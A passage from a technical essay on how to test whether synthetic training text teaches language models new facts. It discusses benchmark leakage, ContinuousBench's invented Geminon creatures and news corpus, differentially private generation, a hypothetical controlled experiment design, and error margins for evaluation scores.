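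Another solution is to compare models whose training text contains the same leaks. In *Beyond Rephrasing*, Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026) generated 686,000 textbooks and removed those that shared a 13-gram with a test. The overlaps affected about 0.07% of tokens in both the books and their sources. They then trained one model on whole books and another on the same text with each section as a separate document. The model trained on whole books scored 1.02 points higher on average over 28 benchmarks. A reworded question that escaped the filter would be in both training sets, so it is unlikely to explain the difference. It could still explain part of the generated books' 1.09-point advantage over natural books, which contain different text.

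### Reworded leaks in practice

*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) reports that the training data of Olmo 3, an open model, contained many reworded test items, even though its developers had worked hard to filter out duplicates. Fine-tuning models on a realistic number of such items significantly raised their accuracy even on other items from the same benchmark, so the effect went beyond memorising particular answers.

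In more controlled experiments, reworded items raised accuracy on MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, by up to 22 percentage points, while accuracy on a control benchmark stayed flat. The researchers recommend always reporting a control from the same domain, because a gain on the target benchmark alone suggests shallow learning. But the control does not always separate shallow learning from generalisation, since reworded items from MBPP, a programming benchmark, also raised scores on HumanEval, another programming benchmark.

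This advice suits claims about general skills better than claims about a particular source. A student that has learned a company's manuals should improve on questions about those manuals but not on questions about another company's, which is the same pattern that shallow learning produces. New questions about the same documents are a better control for testing knowledge of a source.

### Training on the nearest and farthest samples

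Instead of trying to decide which texts are leaks, researchers can test whether the texts most similar to the test are responsible for the gain. This is how Alemohammad and colleagues found that self-generated text unlike GSM8K helped a model as much as text that was more like it. They first removed anything that shared a run of 8 with a test item. Then they gave each remaining synthetic sample $x$ a score,

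$$s(x) = \max_j \cos\big(h(x), h(b_j)\big),$$

where $b_j$ is the $j$-th benchmark item and $h$ converts a text into its embedding. The score is the similarity between the sample and the test item it most resembles. They then split the samples at a score of 0.35 and trained a separate model on each group, with identical settings.

Equal gains from the more and less similar text are stronger evidence against leakage than a low count of matches, because the comparison directly tests the effect on the score. The detector doesn't have to be perfect. If leaked questions caused the gain, and the embeddings could recognise paraphrases of them at all, the model trained on less similar text should have gained less.

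The threshold of 0.35 is low, though. Alemohammad and colleagues chose it because texts below it are clearly unrelated, but they note that unrelated texts often score above it too, so the more similar group may have contained no real leaks. The experiment shows that the model could improve without text that resembled the test, but it doesn't measure how much a few leaked questions would have added.

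The control is also harder to interpret when the synthetic text comes from a source corpus. The samples nearest to a question about Odo's birthplace are the ones that mention his birthplace, and a student trained without them will do worse whether they were leaked questions or ordinary statements of the fact. A lower score therefore would not prove leakage, though an equal score would count against it. The method works best for skills, which a student can practise on text about other subjects.

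### ContinuousBench

Studies of biographies and two-hop questions prevent leaks by asking about invented people. Liu, Rosenblatt and colleagues (2026) extend this idea in *ContinuousBench*, a benchmark they plan to regenerate every three months with a new source corpus and new questions.

They designed it to evaluate synthetic text with differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any single record can influence the output. A hospital might use such text to let others learn from its clinical notes without learning about individual patients. A number $\varepsilon$ sets the limit, and a smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger privacy.

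Earlier tests of synthetic text had three problems: the model might already know the answers, the task might reward imitation of style, or a strong generator might pass its own knowledge to a weaker student. The generator may also have seen the supposedly private data before. *SynBench* (2025) found that about half the training samples in one such dataset also appeared in a public collection of pretraining text.

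ContinuousBench has two source corpora, and the experiments used a version of each with about 200,000 training examples.

Geminon is about fictional creatures in the style of Pokémon. For each creature, the procedure generates an index entry with its type, ability, size, numerical strengths and the forms it evolves into. It then produces articles in several formats, and each article contains some of these facts. Boreling, for example, is an ice-type creature that evolves into Borelash and then Borastat. The questions come from the index entries ("What are the types of Boreling?"), so the correct answers are known from the start. In the main test, each fact appears in about 200 articles.

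News consists of real articles published after the models' training data ends. Liu and colleagues group the articles by event, generate questions about each event, and look for articles that support each answer. They count an article only if Gemini, Google's language model, gets the answer wrong without it and right with it. One question is who was the match referee when India played Pakistan at cricket on 14 September 2025. Gemini first named the wrong person, and the researchers found 648 articles that support the correct answer. The main test uses only questions with at least 200 supporting articles.

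The generator and the student start as identical copies of Gemma 3, Google's open model, to keep out the knowledge of a stronger model. The generator trains on the real corpus, then writes new documents in the same style. The student trains only on those documents and takes a closed-book test. The table compares its accuracy, in per cent, with that of a student trained on the real corpus and one given no further training.

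| Training text | Geminon, 1B | Geminon, 4B | News, 1B | News, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.1 | 9.6 | 14.1 |
| Real corpus | 88.2 | 96.4 | 51.3 | 70.4 |
| Synthetic, no privacy limit | 86.3 | 92.5 | 53.0 | 65.5 |
| Synthetic, $\varepsilon$ = 100 | 6.9 | 13.7 | 13.7 | 20.6 |

The first two rows show that the test works: students score near zero on Geminon before training and learn nearly all of it from the corpus. The third row is some of the clearest evidence in this field that synthetic text can carry new facts from a source to a student. The 4B student's score rose from 1.1% to 92.5% without training on any real articles, and the generator had no outside knowledge of the creatures to pass on.

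But the articles directly state the answers to these questions, so the result covers restating facts, not combining them. The synthetic text also did not improve much on the source. In three of the four settings it did slightly worse, probably because the source already stated each fact about 200 times.

For facts that appeared only once, however, the 4B student answered 5.0% of questions correctly after training on the real corpus and 2.1% after training on synthetic text, compared with 0.9% before training. The generator had to learn each fact before it could write about it, and it learned facts stated only once as badly as other models do. Methods such as EntiGraph avoid this problem by placing the document in the generator's prompt. Liu and colleagues did not test such a method, although a corpus with known single-mention facts would be ideal for testing one.

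### What privacy removed

Differentially private text carried over very little of this knowledge. With $\varepsilon$ = 10, the 4B student scored 3.9% on Geminon and 5.8% on News, and its News score was lower than with no training.

The private generator preserved the style, mix of topics and structure of the Geminon articles, but not the facts about particular creatures. Accuracy fell from 92.5% to 3.9%, while MAUVE, a measure of how closely one collection of text resembles another, fell only from 0.83 to 0.73. Anyone who judged the synthetic text by its resemblance to the source would have missed the failure.

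To find out where the facts were lost, Liu and colleagues trained the student directly on the real articles instead of the synthetic text, with the same privacy limits. The student did only slightly better, so much of the loss must occur when a model learns under these limits. They suggest that the cause is the training method, which restricts how much any one example can change the model. Rare words such as names and numbers require the largest changes, so the restriction would affect them most.

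Private Evolution also failed. It uses an existing model to generate texts, without training it, and keeps the ones most similar to the private data. Students trained on these texts scored 0.2% on Geminon. Selection can't recover a fact that the model never generates. This is a good reason to test on new facts, because the method might look successful on familiar subjects, where the model can already produce the relevant facts.

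### Invented facts or recent news?

Invented facts give the tester more control, because the tester knows every correct answer, can decide how often each fact appears and can produce a new world whenever the old one leaks. An invented name may still hint at the answer. For example, "Boreling" sounds like "boreal", which suggests an ice type. But the untrained models scored only about 1%, so such hints helped very little.

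The main weakness of testing on Geminon is that fictional creatures have few connections with anything else a model knows, so the test barely measures how well a model combines a source with background knowledge. Invented articles are also more regular than real ones, with the same set of attributes for every creature. A method that does well on Geminon might do much worse on a firm's emails.

News has the variety, errors and contradictions of real text, but the model often already knows its people and places, which makes answers easier to guess. The untrained 4B model scored 14.1% on News, perhaps because it could guess from a few likely answers, as an experienced cricket follower could when asked to name a referee. The tester also depends on a language model to decide which articles support an answer. Since major events appear in hundreds of articles, the main News test provides little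 evidence about facts that a source mentions only once.

A recent date does not guarantee that test material is new either. Mehta notes that new coding competitions may reuse old problems, and a news article may repeat facts that were public long before. The date also has to be later than the training data of every model involved. If a student model from early 2025 learned from text written by a generator trained in 2026, the news in that text might come from the generator's own training data rather than the source. ContinuousBench avoids this by using the same model for both roles, but anyone testing a stronger generator has to check its cutoff separately.

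Both kinds of test become unreliable once their questions and answers are on the web. A new invented world is easy to generate, but a new test on recent events needs events from after the model's training cutoff, which moves forward with each new model. If a method has to work on real documents, it makes sense to use invented facts to establish that the student learned from the source, and recent documents to check that the method still works on ordinary text.

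## What would a sound experiment look like?

Most studies of synthetic text control for one or two of the possible causes of a higher score, but a single experiment could control for most of them. Suppose a team wants to test a new method in which a generator reads several documents together and writes prose and question-answer pairs about them. All results of this experiment are hypothetical.

### The corpus and the questions

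A sound experiment would start with a database of invented facts and use templates to turn it into documents. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) also starts with the facts and then produces its test documents from them, without using a language model.

The database describes 400 villages with five married couples each. All the people are fictional and have unique names. Every village has two documents of about 600 tokens, a marriage register and a birth roll. For example, one village's register lists Mara as married to Odo, always with Mara first, and its birth roll gives Odo's birthplace as Lund. The team assigns birthplaces at random from 100 real towns, five in each of 20 countries. Some of the towns are obscure, and the student may not know where they are.

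For the exposed half of the villages, the generator reads both documents together and may write anything that follows from them. For the held-out half, it reads one document at a time, so it can't connect Mara with Lund. A program deletes any held-out passage that mentions Odo before Mara or names a country, and the generator writes replacements until both halves have the same amount of text. Marriages never cross village boundaries, just as Karmim and colleagues kept friends and enemies within the same half.

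The team has to split the corpus by village, not by question, because questions drawn from the same village could otherwise easily end up in both sets. Qiu (2026) reports a similar problem in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*. Qiu divided variants of school maths problems into two sets, separately at each level of difficulty, and most of the original problems behind the first set also had variants in the second.

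| Level | Question | Number | Correct by guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restatement | Who is Mara's spouse? Where was Odo born? | 4,000 | 0% and 1% |
| Reversal | Who is Odo's spouse? | 2,000 | 0% |
| Combination | Where was Mara's spouse born? | 2,000 | 1% |
| Outside fact | In which country was Odo born? | 2,000 | 5% |
| Transfer | Birthplace questions about 200 new villages, with their documents in the prompt | 1,000 that need one fact, 1,000 that need two | 20% |

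Each student answers every question twice, once immediately and once with a chain of thought. Each answer is a single name, so a program can grade it against the database. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from an international network of government AI institutes, advises evaluators to check automated grading against human judgement on a representative sample. Here that mostly means looking for variant spellings.

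### The training arms

All the students start as copies of the same model with 8 billion parameters. They differ only in what they train on:

- nothing;
- the raw source, repeated;
- rephrasings of the source;
- text that a stronger outside model writes with the method under test;
- text that the same outside model writes with the same method about an unrelated source, namely another 400 villages with different people;
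- text that the student model itself writes about the original source with the method under test.

Every arm except the first gets 100 million tokens, about 200 times the size of the source, and the same share of ordinary web text to limit forgetting. Tang and colleagues likewise matched EntiGraph's token budget.

Equal training budgets put the raw source at a disadvantage because the student has to read it about 200 times. The team therefore also reports each arm at its best stopping point. It chooses the stopping points and learning rates using questions about 40 other villages that are in the corpus but not in the test. In *Synthetic Mixed Training*, Han and colleagues tried two or three learning rates for each configuration and reported the best accuracy. If researchers use the test questions to choose the best result, some of the reported gain is due to luck.

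Two documents about the same village must never share a training sequence, since a student might link facts simply because they appeared together.

The team trains three students per arm, each with a different random seed. This allows a null test like the one in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), which compares two samples of the same model. If two students from the same arm differ by six points, a six-point difference between arms is weak evidence that the arms differ. The paper also uses positive controls, conditions with a known effect. Here, a suitable control is a student trained on template text that states every fact 200 times. If even that student learns little, the fault lies in the training setup. Liu and colleagues trained students on the real Geminon articles for the same reason.

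### Hypothetical results

The table gives accuracy in per cent when students answer immediately, averaged over the three students in each arm.

| Training text | Restatement | Reversal, held out | Combination, exposed | Combination, held out | Outside fact, exposed | Transfer, two facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 58 |
| None, with retrieval | 95 | 94 | 81 | 81 | 80 | – |
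| Raw source | 12 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 57 |
| Rephrasings | 60 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 14 | 59 |
| Method under test | 80 | 2 | 62 | 6 | 66 | 71 |
| Method, unrelated source | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 70 |
| Method, self-generated | 72 | 1 | 50 | 5 | 48 | 69 |

**Share of the retrieval gain.** This compares what training adds with what looking things up adds:

$$R = \frac{A_{\text{trained}} - A_{\text{none}}}{A_{\text{retrieval}} - A_{\text{none}}},$$

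where $A$ is accuracy. For EntiGraph, Yang and colleagues' figures give 16.73/20.86, or 80%. In the hypothetical experiment, $R$ is 79/94 = 84% for restatement. For combination it is 61/80 = 76% in exposed villages but only 5/80 = 6% in held-out ones. A benchmark that pooled the two halves would report 41%, which describes neither. $R$ also looks better when the search program is poor, so the team should report the accuracies beside it.

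**Combination when both facts are known.** This measure, $C$, is one minus the compositionality gap, so it includes only the couples for which the student answered both single questions correctly.

Suppose the student trained with the method recalls both facts for 650 of the 1,000 couples in each half. It answers the combined question correctly for 520 of the 650 couples in exposed villages and 52 of the 650 in held-out villages, so $C$ is 80% and 8% respectively.

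In exposed villages, the student also answers the combined questions for 100 of the other 350 couples, although it missed at least one of the single facts for each of these couples. It can hardly have derived those answers, so it must be recalling sentences in which the generator had already linked Mara with Lund.

**The gap between exposed and held-out villages.** This is

$$D = C_{\text{exposed}} - C_{\text{held out}} = 80 - 8 = 72 \text{ points}.$$

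Nearly all of the student's success with combined questions therefore depends on the generator having joined the facts first. If $C$ in held-out villages rises to 74% when the student writes out its reasoning, the student can combine what it has learned, but only when it works step by step.

**Gain beyond the unrelated source.** Subtracting the score of the student trained on the other villages removes whatever practice alone provides:

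$$N = A_{\text{method}} - A_{\text{unrelated}}.$$

For restatement, $N$ is 79 points, because a model learns nothing about Mara's marriage from practice with other people's. For transfer, $N$ is 1 point, because the method raised the transfer score by 13 points and text about any villages would have raised it by 12.

To measure what the outside generator contributed, the team compares the student trained on that generator's text about the original source with the student trained on self-generated text. The first student scored 8 points higher on restatement and 18 points higher on outside facts. The 10-point difference between these gains suggests that the outside generator supplied the countries of some towns whose countries the student did not know.

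### How large is the error?

Another set of equally good questions would have produced slightly different scores. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report from the US standards institute NIST, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish accuracy on a fixed set of questions (benchmark accuracy) from accuracy on all similar questions (generalised accuracy). Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. Someone who claims that a student has learned a source is usually referring to generalised accuracy.

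Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of an accuracy $p$ on $n$ independent questions:

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

The 95% margin is 1.96 times this. For EntiGraph's 56.22% on 4,609 questions it is 1.4 percentage points.

But the questions are not independent, because about 17 of them share each of the 265 articles. A student that has learned an article well will tend to answer several of its questions correctly. If $m$ questions share a source and their results have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance grows by a factor called the design effect,

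$$1 + (m-1)\rho,$$

and the margin grows by its square root. The table shows the margin for EntiGraph's score at different values of $\rho$. Two of them are correlations that Qiu measured on other benchmarks.

| Correlation $\rho$ | Where it comes from | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Independent questions | 1.4 points |
| 0.034 | Programming tasks from the same code repository | 1.8 points |
| 0.1 | Assumed for illustration | 2.3 points |
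| 0.74 | Variants of the same maths problem | 5.2 points |

Miller found that accounting for questions that share a passage made the standard error 3.05 times as large on one reading test, DROP, but only 1.10 times as large on another, RACE-H.

EntiGraph's gain of almost 17 points is far outside any of these margins. On the same benchmark, Focal Rewriting raised Han and colleagues' score by 1.2 points, from 67.0% to 68.2%. That is within the margin for a difference between two such scores, which is about 1.9 points even if the questions are independent.

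That margin treats the two students as if they had taken different tests. They answered the same questions, so a paired comparison, which looks at the difference on each question, is more precise:

$$\mathrm{SE}_{A-B} = \sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_A^2 + \mathrm{SE}_B^2 - 2r\,\mathrm{SE}_A\mathrm{SE}_B},$$

where $r$ is the correlation between the two students' results. If their standard errors are equal and $r$ is 0.5, pairing shrinks the margin by 29%. The benefit can be larger. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, estimates that on HumanEval's 164 programming problems an unpaired comparison needs a difference of 11 points to reach significance. A paired comparison that averages many answers to each problem typically needs 2 to 4.

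The design effect is also why the invented corpus has so many villages. When Qiu drew 100 maths questions from 100 different templates, the score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points, compared with 9.2 points for ten variants of each of ten templates. Twenty villages with 100 couples each would supply as many questions as 400 villages with five couples each, but the score would be much less precise.

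Scores near zero need a different formula for the margin of error, and the held-out questions will produce many of them. If a student answers none of 100 questions correctly, the usual formula gives a margin of zero, as if the result were certain. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one instead. The Wilson interval for 0 out of 100 runs from 0% to 3.7%. In the paper's simulations with 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and less often with fewer questions.

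In the hypothetical experiment, 52 correct answers out of 650 give 8% with a margin of about 2 points, so the student does combine a few facts without writing out its reasoning. The transfer result is inconclusive. With $r$ = 0.5, the 1-point difference between the original and unrelated sources has a margin of 2.8 points, so the interval runs from −1.8 to 3.8 and includes zero. To claim that the sources don't differ, the team has to decide beforehand how small a difference counts as negligible. If it chose 3 points, the question remains open, because the interval extends beyond that.

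The team should also name its main comparison in advance. With six arms and six columns of results, a few differences will look significant by chance. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, calculates paired and clustered errors and corrects for multiple comparisons.

### Small gains on FinanceBench

Han and colleagues used 150 FinanceBench questions, which gives a single score near 50% a 95% margin of error of 8 points. Their trained Llama student scored 52.6%, against 48.0% for the untrained model with RAG. If each score came from one answer per question, an unpaired 95% interval for the 4.6-point gain would run from −6.7 to 15.9 points. If the two models' results on each question were correlated at $r$ = 0.5, a paired interval would run from −3.4 to 12.6, which still includes zero. On the same questions, the trained Qwen student scored 3.3 points below RAG, and that difference is just as uncertain.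 Neither the win nor the loss on FinanceBench is therefore established, though both are counted in the claim that training beats RAG in five of six settings.

Researchers can work this out before running a test. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference $\delta$ at the usual 5% significance level, Miller's formula requires

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,V}{\delta^2}$$

independent questions, where $V$ is the variance of the difference on a single question. For two students near 50% accuracy with $r$ = 0.5, $V$ is 0.25. Detecting a 3-point difference then takes about 2,200 questions, and 150 questions can reliably reveal only differences of 11 points or more.

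Han and colleagues did show error bands on some of their QuALITY curves. They calculated them from eight inference runs, in which the same student answered the same questions again. Wang explains why this is not enough by splitting the variance of a score into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar A) = \frac{1}{n}\left(\mathrm{Var}_x[a_x] + \frac{\mathbb{E}_x[\sigma_x^2]}{K}\right).$$

Here $a_x$ is the student's expected score on question $x$, $\sigma_x^2$ is the variance of its repeated answers to that question, and $K$ is the number of runs. The first part comes from the choice of questions and the second from randomness in the answers. Repeated runs measure only the second. A student that always gives the same answers, 75 right and 75 wrong, will score exactly 50% in all eight runs, so the error band will have no width. Its score on a new set of 150 questions could still easily be 45% or 55%.

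In this case, the choice of questions probably contributed more noise than the sampling of answers, and repeated runs on the same questions measure only the latter. Han and colleagues sampled answers at a temperature of 0.1, which allows very little randomness. On a test about predicting what programs do, Wang found that the choice of questions contributed more noise than the answers at a temperature of 0.2, but less at 0.8. Repeated runs would be sufficient only if the conclusion were limited to those 150 questions.

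Grading adds further error on FinanceBench, because another language model judged the free-form answers. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) found that the usual standard errors in model-graded tests of safety and ideology were 53% to 70% smaller than ones that accounted for the choice of judge and the wording of its prompt. Some of this error may cancel when the same judge grades both students, but not if the judge favours the style that one of them learned in training.

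### What each pattern would support

| Pattern of results | What it supports | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| High scores on restatement and on exposed combinations, held-out combinations near guessing | Memorised restatement, including consequences that the generator wrote out | The student can combine facts, but only when it writes out its reasoning |
| The unrelated source helps as much as the original, and one-fact transfer questions improve as much as two-fact ones | Practice in the format of the test | Better reading of the prompt in general |
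| The outside generator beats self-generated text by more on outside facts than on restatement | Knowledge from the generator | The outside generator explains such facts more clearly |
| The student trained on nothing, or on the unrelated source, scores well above guessing on closed-book questions | Leakage | Names or other details hint at the answers |
| Held-out combinations well above the unrelated-source arm, among couples whose single facts the student knows | Inference by the student | Combined passages that slipped into the held-out text |
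| Two-fact transfer questions improve much more than one-fact ones, whichever villages the training text described | Transfer of a skill | More reliable use of a skill that the student already had |

The team can investigate some of the rival explanations with little extra work. If it suspects leakage, it can reassign the birthplaces, generate a new corpus and see whether students still give the old answers. It can also search the held-out text again for passages that mention both Mara and Lund.

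Other cases need more arms or remain ambiguous. The student trained on unrelated villages has no facts about Mara, so this arm can't show whether practice makes such facts easier to recall. In Han and colleagues' experiments, training on medical questions raised QuALITY scores when the student also trained on documents about the stories. Subtracting the unrelated-source arm's score would therefore attribute some of the benefit of practice to the original source. A seventh arm could mix rephrasings of the original source with question-answer pairs about the other villages.

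The stronger generator's 8-point advantage on restatement also has several possible explanations. The couples are fictional, so the advantage cannot come from facts about them in the generator's training data, but the generator may have written more varied text, made fewer mistakes or explained things in a way that suited the student. Rating samples of the text for variety and accuracy would help separate these explanations, although the two qualities tend to improve together in stronger models.

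A single answer per question also cannot show whether training gave the student a new skill or made an existing one more reliable. Giving the untrained student hundreds of attempts at each transfer question, as Cheng and colleagues did, would help but might not be conclusive.
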